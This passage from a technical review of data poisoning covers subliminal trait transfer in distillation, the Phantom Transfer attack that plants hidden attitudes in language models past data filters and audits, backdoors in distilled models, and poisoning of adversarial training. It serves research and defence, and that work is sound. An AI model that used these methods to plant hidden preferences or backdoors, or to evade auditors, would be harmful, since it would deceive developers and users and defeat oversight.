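
Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small dataset, but that a general shift towards the teacher's trait becomes the simpler solution when data is plentiful or the update is tightly constrained. Penalties on the size of the update, normally used to limit side effects, also strengthened the transfer. Their figures are near the upper end of what a developer should expect, because they reported each configuration at the learning rate that produced the strongest trait.

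Nief and colleagues also found that a student trained under one system prompt mostly showed the trait under that prompt. In one comparison, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt from training and 12.9% with no system prompt. The original model named them 8.9% of the time. This finding still stands, since Feng and colleagues evaluated their students with the default prompt used in training and so did not test it. An auditor who tests a model under a different prompt could miss most of the effect.

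### What the student learns

Blank and colleagues explain the transfer through steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that shift a model's behaviour in a consistent direction when added to its internal activations. They computed one for each trait by averaging the difference between the model's activations with and without the trait's system prompt. When they added this vector to the teacher without any prompt, the teacher generated number lists that transmitted the trait. Removing the vector while keeping the prompt eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Fine-tuning gave the student a vector closely aligned with the teacher's, and undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the new behaviour.

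This account predicts some of the failures. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly did not make Qwen name the animal, and preferences for these animals did not transfer either. The account also explains why a shared base model matters. A vector that represents owls in one model also affects the numbers it generates, in ways peculiar to that model. Learning to imitate those effects should not move a different model towards its own representation of owls.

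*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal in the data to rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of the training loss removed most of the transfer. This account of where the signal lies in the text is compatible with the earlier explanation of what it changes in the student.

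Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, connect the two with a measure of how much each training example favours the trait. For a response r to a prompt p, they define

G = log P(r | p, trait prompt) − log P(r | p, neutral prompt).

G is positive when the trait prompt makes the response more likely. Its average over the trait-bearing teacher's responses equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's output distributions with and without the prompt, so the average is positive whenever the prompt changes the distribution at all. For example, if the prompt changes the probabilities of two digits from 10% each to 12% and 8%, the average of G is about 0.004 per digit. That is far too little to identify a suspicious list, but it adds up to about 400 across 100,000 digits. In the experiments, G barely predicted the effect of a single training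 step (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27), but training on groups of examples with higher G produced clearly more movement towards the trait over 200 steps.

Liu and colleagues also trained students on data from three model families. Teachers that favoured owls produced owl preferences of 7% to 29% in students built on the same model and at most about 2% in any others. Harmful behaviour reached 45% in one same-model student and stayed below 1% in every student built on a different model. Penalising movement along the trait's direction during training reduced harmful answers in Qwen from 29.5% to 6.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. But the defender must already know which trait to look for, and the researchers did not test the penalty against an attacker who tries to evade it.

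### Phantom Transfer

The need for a shared base model would limit an attacker considerably. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) removed that limit with a related attack that uses ordinary questions and answers. The victim is a laboratory that fine-tunes a model on short answers to the 52,000 prompts of Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, to make it more concise. In the system prompt, the researchers told the teacher model that wrote the answers, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, to have a positive attitude to one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom.

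Two filters then removed answers that visibly referred to the target. One searched for about 100 text patterns per target, such as "Parliament" and "sterling" for the United Kingdom. The other, a language model given an explanation of how the attack worked, rated every answer three times for positive sentiment towards the target, and an answer was discarded if any rating was above zero. One example that passed both filters converts 15 degrees Celsius to "59°".

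The researchers trained four students on the results and asked each one 50 versions of questions such as "Name your favourite country". Students trained on concise answers without the hidden attitude almost never named the target. The poisoned students often did, in nearly all combinations of teacher, student and target, including when GPT-4.1 was trained on Gemma's answers. The attack also worked on three students from other model families, but its success varied by target, with a Qwen3 student naming Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%.

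Draganov and colleagues tested 11 data-level defences, including a control that deleted a random 10% of the examples. The others looked for unusual word frequencies, asked a language model to flag suspicious examples, had another model paraphrase every answer, or searched for outliers in a numerical representation of the text. Some had advantages that no real defender would have. The informed judge received a description of the attack and its target, and the trained classifier had learned from actual poisoned examples for all four targets. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after training on data from Gemma.

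| Target | Random 10% removed | Informed judge | Paraphrasing | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

The word-frequency filters and language-model judges each flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same as their false-alarm rate on clean data. The basic versions of the same filters caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset. No defence stopped all four attacks, but some helped more than the paper's phrase "marginal reductions" suggests. Paraphrasing cut the Reagan result by more than two thirds, and the classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely. Each test had only 50 questions, so some of the differences between results are probably due to chance.

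The attacker in these experiments controlled every answer in the dataset. Smaller tests showed that the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number: 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Some backdoor attacks instead depend mainly on the number of poisoned documents. Open-ended requests such as "tell me a story" gave more than 50% success, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended ones, presumably because the more open-ended requests leave the teacher more freedom in choosing its words.

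That freedom suggests a different mechanism from the one behind the number lists. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in the Phantom Transfer data, which language-model judges and human readers could often identify. Different models might share such associations between wording and subject because they were all trained on similar text. The answers that the informed judge removed from the pro-UK data hint at this, since they included "Bin liners" in a list of party supplies. When Draganov and colleagues tried to reproduce the attack with steering vectors, success stayed below 20% in most settings, which also suggests that the two effects differ. Filtering may still be hard even when the traces are readable, because a reader may recognise a preference across hundreds of answers without being able to say which ones to delete.

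Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers cannot rely on data-level defences alone. They recommend checking where data comes from, auditing models after training, and using white-box methods, which inspect a model's internal activations, for instance by comparing them before and after fine-tuning. In their own audits, direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" raised suspicion in every test of the poisoned model, but also in 30% of tests of a clean one. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished the two models. Audits did worse when the researchers made the preference conditional, so that the model favoured Catholicism mainly when the user mentioned Reagan.

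### Backdoors in distilled language models

A preference such as a love of owls can affect everything a teacher writes, but a backdoor may not affect its answers to clean prompts, just as many image backdoors don't affect the outputs for clean images. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* with six backdoored Llama 2 models whose triggers made them answer harmful requests. They distilled each model on the Alpaca dataset, using its token probabilities. Every student's attack success rate was below 6%.

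For five of the six, the success rate in the teacher was only 10% to 37%, so there was little to pass on. The sixth is stronger evidence, because its rate fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student. De Muri and colleagues attribute the failures to triggers that rarely appear in ordinary prompts. Attackers choose rare triggers so that nobody sets them off by accident, but that rarity also keeps the triggers out of the distillation data.

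The same paper warns against relying on this result. An attacker who can anticipate the distillation data can design a trigger that overlaps with its ordinary content, and the teacher's probabilities then carry traces of the backdoor even on clean prompts. The attack's success rate in students reached about 60%, while students of clean teachers gave harmful answers roughly 10% to 20% of the time. Knowing the exact dataset helped the attacker, but designing the trigger from another dataset in the same language or subject area was often enough. In all of these experiments, the student had access to the teacher's probabilities.

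Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues compared the two channels in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (October 2026). They gave some teachers a backdoor that made them refuse requests, and trained others on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Each teacher then trained students through text or probabilities, on either number lists or Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. None of the distillation data showed the backdoor in action. The table gives averages over four students, using the trigger that transferred best.

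| Channel | Refusals when the trigger is present | Change in GPQA score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Text, number lists | 1.1% | +3.2 |
| Text, ordinary instructions | 1.1% | +4.8 |
| Probabilities, number lists | 5.0% | +1.9 |
| Probabilities, ordinary instructions | 57.5% | +4.8 |

The highest refusal rate, 85.5%, was in a student trained on its teacher's probabilities for ordinary instructions. When the same student was trained on the same teacher's text instead, the rate was 1.5%, no higher than before distillation. The backdoor result is therefore clear, at least for these models and triggers. The GPQA gains from number lists are much less certain. In a control experiment with the smallest student, text from a teacher never trained on GPQA raised the score by 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 for text from the GPQA-trained teacher.

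However, text is not always safe. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* mentions other work in which subliminal learning did transfer backdoors, and Phantom Transfer's conditional preferences also passed through text. The prompts can also contain the trigger. If a developer gathers prompts from public sources, an attacker may be able to plant some that contain the trigger, and a backdoored teacher will then write the attacker's chosen response into the training data.

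In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained student models on a teacher's outputs for 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained a rare string that made the teacher refuse. To find out how much the teacher contributed, they also trained students without one, using human-written answers to the clean prompts and a fixed refusal for the other 150. When the string came at the end of the prompt, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher as with one. But a smaller Qwen student refused on only about 10% of triggered prompts without a teacher, compared with 62% after training on the teacher's text and 95% when it also matched the teacher's probabilities.

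The text-only student and the student with no teacher were trained on the same triggered examples, so the extra 52 points must come from the other 2,850 answers, which contained no trigger. Sumit and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a student fits the text of a related model more easily than human writing, leaving more capacity for the few poisoned examples.

Sumit and colleagues also measured each backdoor's specificity by subtracting the average refusal rate on six other short strings from the rate on the real trigger. Some Qwen teachers refused 99% of prompts ending in any of these strings. Almost any unusual ending caused a refusal, which their near-perfect attack success rate did not show. Their students refused 95% of prompts with the real trigger and 44% with the other strings. The researchers therefore advise auditors to test teacher and student on the same inputs, try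 the trigger in several positions and train a comparison student without the teacher.

### Degrading outputs to deter copying

The owner of a commercial model may want to poison its students deliberately, because competitors can train on the model's answers, often in breach of its terms of service. An owner who cannot tell these competitors from ordinary customers can try to make the answers less useful as training data. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine versions of this idea, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher and a student that trained on every answer as received.

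Most of the defences had little effect. Paraphrasing the answers as freely as possible gave the student model a score of 69.4% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 67.8% without any defence. Replacing 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones barely changed its maths and coding results and lowered its score for general conversation from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. Only removing the step-by-step reasoning made a large difference, cutting the maths score to 31.4%, but it did not affect coding. The student was already a capable model before distillation, which may partly explain why bad data did so little damage.

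A competitor is also unlikely to stop training its model after distillation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers many times, and training makes its correct attempts more likely. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) applied this to students of a teacher protected by antidistillation sampling. This defense alters the teacher's choice of tokens so that models trained on its text perform worse. The paper tested three strengths of the defense, which reduced the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%.

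The defence appeared to work immediately after distillation, when the affected students did worse than a student trained on unaltered text. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up with that student and did better than a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, so the competitor had still gained from copying. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, which Javaheri and colleagues attribute to the teacher having become very bad.

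The experiment used a single student, a 0.5-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family, and the paper notes that reinforcement-learning results on some Qwen models do not carry over to others. The recovery is also limited evidence about poisoning in general, because rewards for correct maths answers can correct faulty maths but give a model no reason to lose a hidden preference or a backdoor that leaves those answers unchanged. For the model's owner, the loss of performance is the more immediate problem, since Javaheri and colleagues judge that even a 10% loss would probably be too much to impose on paying customers.

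## Adversarial training on poisoned data

Owners of images can make their data less useful to people who copy it by slightly changing every image before publishing it. A model trained on the changed images performs badly on ordinary ones. Adversarial training undoes most of the damage from this availability attack, even though it was designed to resist evasion. It is less reliable against attackers who expect it, and it sometimes makes backdoors stronger.

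### The min-max objective

If ℓ(θ; x, y) is the loss on a single example, adversarial training solves

min_θ (1/n) Σ_i max_{‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(θ; x_i + δ_i, y_i).

For each batch of images, the learner searches for the perturbations δ_i that raise the loss most, usually with about ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). It then updates θ on the perturbed images, keeping their original labels. The learner repeats this search from scratch each time an image comes up, because the model has changed since the last search. A typical budget ε for images is 8/255, or 8 brightness levels per pixel.

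Adversarial training is slow because its ten search steps add about ten forward and backward passes to each ordinary one. It also lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reaches about 95% with ordinary training and 85% with adversarial training at this budget.

In a poisoned dataset, x_i is already an altered image, so the search covers inputs close to that image instead of the original. Whether the search helps depends on how far the attacker moved the image and whether the label y_i is correct.

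### Recovering accuracy after an availability attack

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) mounted an availability attack with little computation and without solving the bilevel problem. They trained a network on clean data, ran an evasion attack against it on every training image, and kept the original labels. A new ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images altered by at most 8/255 classified only 6.25% of clean test images correctly, down from 94.56% and below the 10% expected from guessing. Random noise of the same size only lowered accuracy to 90.52%, so the direction of the changes matters much more than their size.

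The attack works because it attaches useful features to the wrong labels. In one version, every dog picture carries faint changes that make the first network classify it as a cat. The pictures are still labeled "dog", so a new network trained on them learns to associate these changes with dogs. Clean cat pictures have the same features, so the new network classifies them as dogs. When Fowl and colleagues relabeled each altered image with the first network's prediction, accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, which supports this explanation. A victim cannot relabel the images this way because doing so requires a network trained on the clean data.

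Even meaningless patterns can poison training data. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) generated one random pattern for each class and added it to every image in that class, which took about six seconds for all of CIFAR-10. A network trained normally on the result reached only 10.12% accuracy on clean images, apparently because it had learned to recognise little besides the patterns.

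Adversarial training largely defeats both attacks. Tao and colleagues tested six kinds of poison with a limit of 8/255 and measured accuracies of 9% to 61% after ordinary training and 83% to 87% after adversarial training. Adding random noise during training barely helped. Fowl and colleagues obtained 83.01% accuracy on their own class-targeted poison with adversarial training, and no more than 25% with any of the six other defences they tried.

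A short argument explains why. Suppose that the attacker moved an image from x to x + p, with ‖p‖ ≤ ε, and left its correct label y alone. One of the perturbations available in the learner's search is δ = −p, which restores the original image. The worst loss near the poisoned image is therefore at least as high as the loss on the original:

ℓ(θ; x, y) ≤ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(θ; x + p + δ, y).

Tao and colleagues proved the same inequality for averages over whole data distributions, so a model with a low adversarial loss on the poisoned data must have a low ordinary loss on the clean data. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a model, and it does not apply if the labels are wrong or the attacker's changes exceed ε.

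In practice a smaller budget is often enough. When the attacks changed CIFAR-10 images by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5, the best training budget was about 0.4 for the poisons that added one optimised pattern to each class, 0.25 for those computed image by image, and 0.1 for the random patterns. A victim who does not know which attack to expect has to guess the budget, and one that is too large lowers accuracy somewhat.

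Adversarial training can reduce accuracy more than the attack it defends against. Fowl and colleagues point out that it lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet data from 76.13% to 47.91%. A victim who has some clean images may do better with ordinary training. When 20% of CIFAR-10 was clean and the rest poisoned, ordinary training reached 88.23% accuracy, more than adversarial training achieves on an entirely clean set. Training on the clean 20% alone gave about the same accuracy, so the poisoned images added almost nothing but did no harm.

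In one 2021 result, adversarial training on data poisoned to make each image easier to classify correctly reached 86.74% accuracy, higher than the 85.18% it reached on clean data. Research in 2022 gave a less favorable explanation for this apparent improvement.

### Strengthening weak features

The 2021 theorem covers only ordinary accuracy. If the learner uses its whole budget to undo the poison, it may have none left to protect the model from evasion. Tao and colleagues' 2022 stability attack exploits this gap, and a small statistical model shows how it works.

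Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. The first feature is strong, with mean y. The other d are weak, with mean ηy, where η is small. All d + 1 features have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In this example, η = 0.1, d = 300 and σ = 1/3, and an evader can shift every feature by up to ε = 0.2.

The most accurate classifier on unaltered inputs computes a weighted sum, giving the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of 0.1. For an example with y = +1, the sum has mean 1 + 300 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 4 and standard deviation 2/3. The mean is six standard deviations above zero, so the error rate is about one in a billion. With the strong feature alone, the mean is three standard deviations above zero and the error rate is 0.13%. Ordinary training therefore favors using the weak features, since they make the classifier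 more accurate on unaltered inputs.

The evader can exploit the weak features by shifting each one by 0.2 against the label. This changes its mean from 0.1 to −0.1, so all 300 now favour the wrong class on average. Even if the evader leaves the strong feature alone, the mean of the sum drops to 1 − 3 = −2, three standard deviations below zero, and the classifier that uses all the features is right at most 0.13% of the time. If the evader shifts the strong feature by 0.2 as well, the classifier that uses only that feature still has a mean of 0.8, which is 2.4 standard deviations above zero, and is right 99.2% of the time.

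On clean data, adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 finds the second classifier. During training, the worst-case shift moves each weak feature's mean from 0.1 to −0.1, so any positive weight on that feature raises the loss. Negative weights do not help either, because the shift then goes the other way, and the learner therefore gives the weak features no weight.

The poisoner prevents this by shifting every feature 0.2 towards the correct label before training. The strong feature's mean becomes 1.2 and each weak feature's mean becomes 0.3. Adversarial training then subtracts 0.2 from each mean, which restores the clean values of 1 and 0.1. The learner is therefore in effect solving the ordinary problem on clean data, and it finds the accurate but fragile classifier.

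| Training data | Mean of strong feature | Mean of each weak feature | Features used after adversarial training | Accuracy under evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.1 | strong only | 99.2% |
| Shifted towards the wrong label | 0.8 | −0.1 | strong only | 99.2% |
| Shifted towards the correct label | 1.2 | 0.3 | all | at most 0.13% |

The middle row corresponds to the attack by Fowl and colleagues, which raises the loss on each image. It does more damage to ordinary training, but here it does none to adversarial training. The poison that does harm adversarial training makes every training example look easier, so Tao and colleagues call it hypocritical.

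A larger budget of ε + η = 0.3 solves the problem because the training shift then brings the weak features' mean down to zero, and the model again gives them no weight. Tao and colleagues prove that any smaller budget leaves some weight on all of them, although accuracy recovers before that weight reaches zero. In this example, accuracy under evasion is 4% with a budget of 0.25, 66% with 0.28 and 92% with 0.29.

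For arbitrary data, they extend the earlier argument to prove that a budget of 2ε suffices against any poisoner limited to ε. An evader can move a clean test input by up to ε, and the poisoner can move a training image by up to ε, so every input within ε of an original image is within 2ε of its poisoned copy. The adversarial loss on the poisoned data at 2ε is therefore at least as high as the adversarial loss on the clean data at ε. As before, the bound is only useful if the learner can make the loss on the poisoned data small, which gets harder as the budget grows.

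### Stability attacks on images

To apply the idea to CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues first trained a network adversarially for ten epochs with a small budget of 2/255. They then altered each training image by up to 8/255 to lower that network's loss on the correct label. This network has to be slightly robust because the weak features in the statistical model are also slightly robust, resisting shifts smaller than η but not larger ones. Poison made with a network that had no adversarial training, or much more of it, did less damage.

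Adversarial training on these images at the usual 8/255 raised ordinary accuracy from 82.17% to 88.07% but lowered robust accuracy from 46.99% to 35.44% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several evasion attacks. Judged by ordinary accuracy alone, the data would have seemed unusually good. The older availability attacks affected robustness much less, leaving accuracy under AutoAttack between 44.79% and 47.25%.

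Robust accuracy fell by a similar amount on other datasets and architectures, including five architectures that the attacker had not used to make the poison. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it fell from 50.50% to 35.43% under AutoAttack.

Raising the training budget to 14/255 restored AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 48.63%, with ordinary accuracy at 80.00%. This was the best setting for standard adversarial training and is 1.75 times the poisoner's limit, a little below the 2ε in the theorem. Blurring the images during training restored robust accuracy only to 40.07%. But a defender has to suspect the attack before choosing a larger budget, and finding a good one requires repeating a slow training procedure several times.

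The attack is also much weaker when the poisoner controls only part of the dataset. The next table gives robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack, for training sets with different shares of clean images. The last column gives the accuracy if the victim discards all the poisoned images.

| Share of clean images | Clean and poisoned images together | Clean images alone |
|---|---|---|
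| 0% | 37.61% | – |
| 10% | 41.51% | 30.65% |
| 20% | 43.66% | 37.99% |
| 40% | 46.98% | 44.95% |
| 60% | 49.20% | 47.17% |
| 80% | 50.56% | 49.78% |
| 100% | 50.63% | 50.63% |

With 80% of the images clean, the damage is less than 0.1 percentage points. At every mixture in the table, the model was also more robust with the poisoned images than without them, so even a perfect filter would have reduced its robustness. The threat is therefore most realistic where one organisation supplies nearly all the training data, as in the example of a company releasing a dataset for outside assessment.

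### Larger changes and single targets

A stability attack leaves ordinary accuracy intact. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) introduces ADVIN, an attack meant to destroy both ordinary and robust accuracy. ADVIN allows changes of up to 32/255 and assumes that the victim trains with the usual 8/255. The original image is then outside the region that the victim searches, so the 2021 theorem no longer applies.

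Poisons computed from an ordinary network had almost no effect on an adversarially trained victim, even with perturbations as large as 32/255. Adversarial training discards the fragile features that an ordinary network uses, so the attacker must compute the poison from an adversarially trained network to get features that survive. The attacker must also assign false classes consistently. If every airplane receives features of cars, every car receives features of birds, and so on around the ten classes, the victim can learn a stable but false rule. Choosing the false class separately for each image didn't work.

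ADVIN combines both ideas. It starts with an untrained network and alternates between altering the images so that the network assigns them to the intended false classes and adversarially training the network to predict those classes. It stops when the network assigns 99% of the altered images to their intended false classes. The victim then receives the altered images with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, ADVIN lowered ordinary accuracy after adversarial training from 85.14% to 56.52% and robust accuracy from 51.71% to 0.57%. Robust accuracy on the training set was above 95%, so the victim's training records would have looked excellent, although testing on clean data would have revealed the problem immediately.

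Wang and colleagues also varied the victim's budget:

| Training budget | Ordinary accuracy, clean data | Ordinary accuracy, poisoned | Robust accuracy, clean data | Robust accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 90.17% | 22.16% | 41.05% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 85.14% | 56.52% | 51.71% | 0.57% |
| 16/255 | 67.94% | 67.36% | 52.54% | 44.25% |
| 32/255 | 34.50% | 32.53% | 29.38% | 27.83% |

When the victim's training budget is 32/255, the theorem applies again and the poison has little effect, but the model is poor even on clean data. At 16/255, half the attacker's limit, training undoes most of the poison's damage, but the larger budget lowers ordinary accuracy by 17 points. ADVIN also needs nearly all the training images to be poisoned. With 80% of the images poisoned and 20% clean, ordinary accuracy was 80.57% and robust accuracy was 37.92%, compared with 73.98% and 35.15% when training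 on the clean images alone.

Targeted poisoning does not require altering the whole dataset, and a bound on average loss gives little protection against it, because changing the prediction for one image in a test set of 10,000 moves accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Adversarial training does, however, obstruct attacks designed for ordinary training. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) reports that gradient matching succeeded 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 against an ordinary ResNet-18. Against a ResNet-18 trained adversarially, even with a budget of only 2/255, it never changed the prediction for the unaltered target, but on TinyImageNet it succeeded 32.5% of the time against adversarial training.

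Gradient matching usually fails against adversarial training because the victim perturbs the poisoned images before training on them, and the gradients of the perturbed images no longer point in the direction the attacker chose. Zhang and colleagues changed the method by computing the gradients on an adversarially trained network and adding a term that raises the poisoned images' own loss. If an image's loss is already close to the highest value nearby, the victim's search for a perturbation that raises the loss will not change the image much.

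The new attack succeeded 62.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, with 4% of the training images altered by up to 16/255. On TinyImageNet it succeeded 97.5% of the time with 0.5% of the images altered, equal to the size of one class. Throughout training, test accuracy was almost the same as that of a model trained on clean data.

These rates come from a setting that favoured the attacker, whose limit was 16/255, eight times the victim's budget of 2/255. The usual budget is 8/255. The rates are also based on only ten targets per dataset. The attack's success also depended on the victim's architecture. When the victim used VGG-11 instead of ResNet-18, the attack never changed the prediction for the unaltered target on either dataset.

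With one poisoned dataset, the attack's success rate rose from 0% after 40 epochs of adversarial training to 62.5% after 60 and 100% after 80. Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test data peaks and then declines. This decline had begun in the two longer runs but not in the shortest. Stopping early is therefore an easy precaution, though this test covered a single target.

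Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack on overall accuracy that puts a small visible sticker, whose pixels can take any value, on every training image. A victim who limits each pixel's change to ε never considers perturbations that would remove the sticker, even if ε is raised moderately. Many backdoor triggers have the same form.

### The dispute over backdoors

In 2020 Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training makes a model more vulnerable to backdoors by helping it memorise the trigger. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues concluded that this finding was correct but incomplete, because the outcome depends on the trigger and on the kind and maximum size of the perturbations used in training.

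Their clearest example uses a 3 × 3 checkerboard as the trigger, added to 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all from the target class. When adversarial training limited the change to each pixel, the backdoor's success rate rose as the limit was raised, and was 100% at 12/255. At 16/255 it fell to nearly zero, but by then accuracy on clean images was only about 70%.

A likely reason for the harm is that small perturbations cannot erase a high-contrast patch. A budget of 8/255 can reduce the difference between a black pixel and a white one by only about 6%, but it erases many of the faint features the model would otherwise use to recognise the target class. In the statistical model, adversarial training drops weak features and keeps strong ones, and a trigger that always comes with the same label is a strong feature. This does not account for the sudden fall at 16/255, which Gao and colleagues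 report but do not explain.

Spatial adversarial training moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. This distorts the checkerboard trigger, and it removed the backdoor with a much smaller loss of accuracy. But it worked poorly against a trigger that blends a faint Hello Kitty picture into the whole image. Adversarial training that limits how much each pixel's value can change was effective against that trigger. The table compares each successful method with random perturbations of a similar kind, chosen to give about the same clean accuracy.

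| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 checkerboard | ordinary | 94.82% | 100% |
| 3 × 3 checkerboard | adversarial, spatial | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| 3 × 3 checkerboard | random spatial changes | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Blended picture | ordinary | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended picture | adversarial, pixel limit 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
| Blended picture | random noise | 86.92% | 56.86% |

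The comparison with random changes shows that searching for the worst perturbation matters. Without that comparison, training on distorted images of any kind might have explained some of the benefit.

Because a defender rarely knows the trigger, Gao and colleagues combined the two methods, allowing both pixel changes of up to 2/255 and small spatial changes. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 97.24% to 2.44%, but also reduced average clean accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%. The combined method did worse on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy dropped from about 76% to 57% and an attack that blended a random pattern into the images still succeeded 22.88% of the time.

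Research on models that already contain a backdoor helps explain why adversarial training can work. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran an untargeted evasion attack, which aims for any wrong class, on a backdoored model. Most of the altered images landed in the backdoor's target class, whereas with a clean model they were spread almost evenly over the classes. In the backdoored model, the altered images also had internal features resembling those of images with the trigger, so the attack had found something like the trigger without being given it.

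If the model then trains on those images with their correct labels, it learns not to respond to the trigger. Methods for repairing backdoored models rely on this. Niu and colleagues nevertheless describe ordinary adversarial training on a poisoned dataset as ineffective against backdoors. The labels probably explain the difference. A poisoned dataset also contains images with the real trigger and the attacker's label, and the min-max objective trains the model to keep that label when the image changes slightly. This reinforces the backdoor that training on clean images weakens.

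### A kernel account of the trade-off

The most detailed recent theory is by Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*. It replaces the deep network with kernel ridge regression, which is an exact model of very wide networks. In this method, the output for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. One common measure of similarity is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2h²),

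where the width h sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

Suppose the attacker adds m nearly identical examples with the label value y_t, and a test input with the trigger has similarity k₀ to them. If the poison dominates near the trigger, it shifts the output for that input by

Δf = k₀ y_t m/(c + m),

where c is the number of training examples times the strength of the penalty on large weights. With c = 20 and k₀ close to 1, 20 poisoned examples move the output by half of y_t, and 180 move it by 90%. Each further example adds less.

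The squared slope of the output at the triggered input, by contrast, is (r²/h⁴)(Δf)², where r is the distance between that input and the poison. For h = 1 and r = 0.1, this is 1% of (Δf)², so the poison can control the prediction while leaving the output almost flat around that input. Granziol concludes that defences that search for unusual slopes or curvature with respect to the input will miss such a backdoor.

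Deep networks seem to produce this situation themselves, because they map images with the same label to similar internal features. In a CIFAR-10 network with 1% poisoned data, the average features of the nine other classes were 5.1 to 6.2 units from those of the target class. Adding the trigger reduced those distances to between 1.1 and 1.8.

The connection with adversarial training comes from a first-order approximation. For small ε, and with the Euclidean length as the measure of change,

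max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ≈ ℓ(θ; x, y) + ε‖∇_x ℓ(θ; x, y)‖,

so adversarial training roughly amounts to a penalty on the slope of the loss with respect to the input. Granziol studies a closely related penalty, κ/2 times the squared slope, and proves that in the kernel model a larger κ always reduces the effective degrees of freedom, a measure of how closely the model can fit its data. A model that fits less closely has more difficulty learning the poison, and also more difficulty learning everything else.

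One step in the explanation seems to be reversed. Granziol interprets the penalty as an increase in h, and says that this makes it harder for poison to stay nearly identical to the triggered input. But "nearly identical" means that r is much smaller than h, and a larger h makes that easier. The result on degrees of freedom does not depend on this step. But that result applies only to one penalty in one kind of model, so it doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that no defence can eliminate poisoning without losing expressive power. A filter that removed only the poisoned examples would be a counterexample.

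The experiments apply the slope penalty to 110-layer networks and do not use adversarial training itself. For the results in the table, 2% of the training images were poisoned, and training used random crops and flips.

| Penalty κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
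| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

After 90 epochs, the strongest penalty nearly eliminates the backdoor, but accuracy is almost six points lower than with the weakest. Granziol describes networks trained with both the penalty and augmentation as the first known to be immune to data poisoning. However, training the same configuration for longer brought the attack success rate back to 70.68% (last row), which contradicts that description.

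Granziol also sees evidence that longer training improves the trade-off, but the gain is small. The long run with the strongest penalty ended at almost the same accuracy and attack success rate as the short run with the middle penalty. The long run with the middle penalty was 1.4 points more accurate than the short run with the weakest, at the same attack success rate. The extra epochs mostly let the network fit its training data, including the poison, more closely.

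## Robustness certificates for models trained on poisoned data

Researchers usually judge adversarial training by attacking the finished model, so a stronger attack may later lower its measured robustness. Randomized smoothing comes with a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the prediction. The proof holds for any model, including one trained on poisoned data, but poisoning can reduce that size, and the prediction may still be wrong.

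### How smoothing produces a radius

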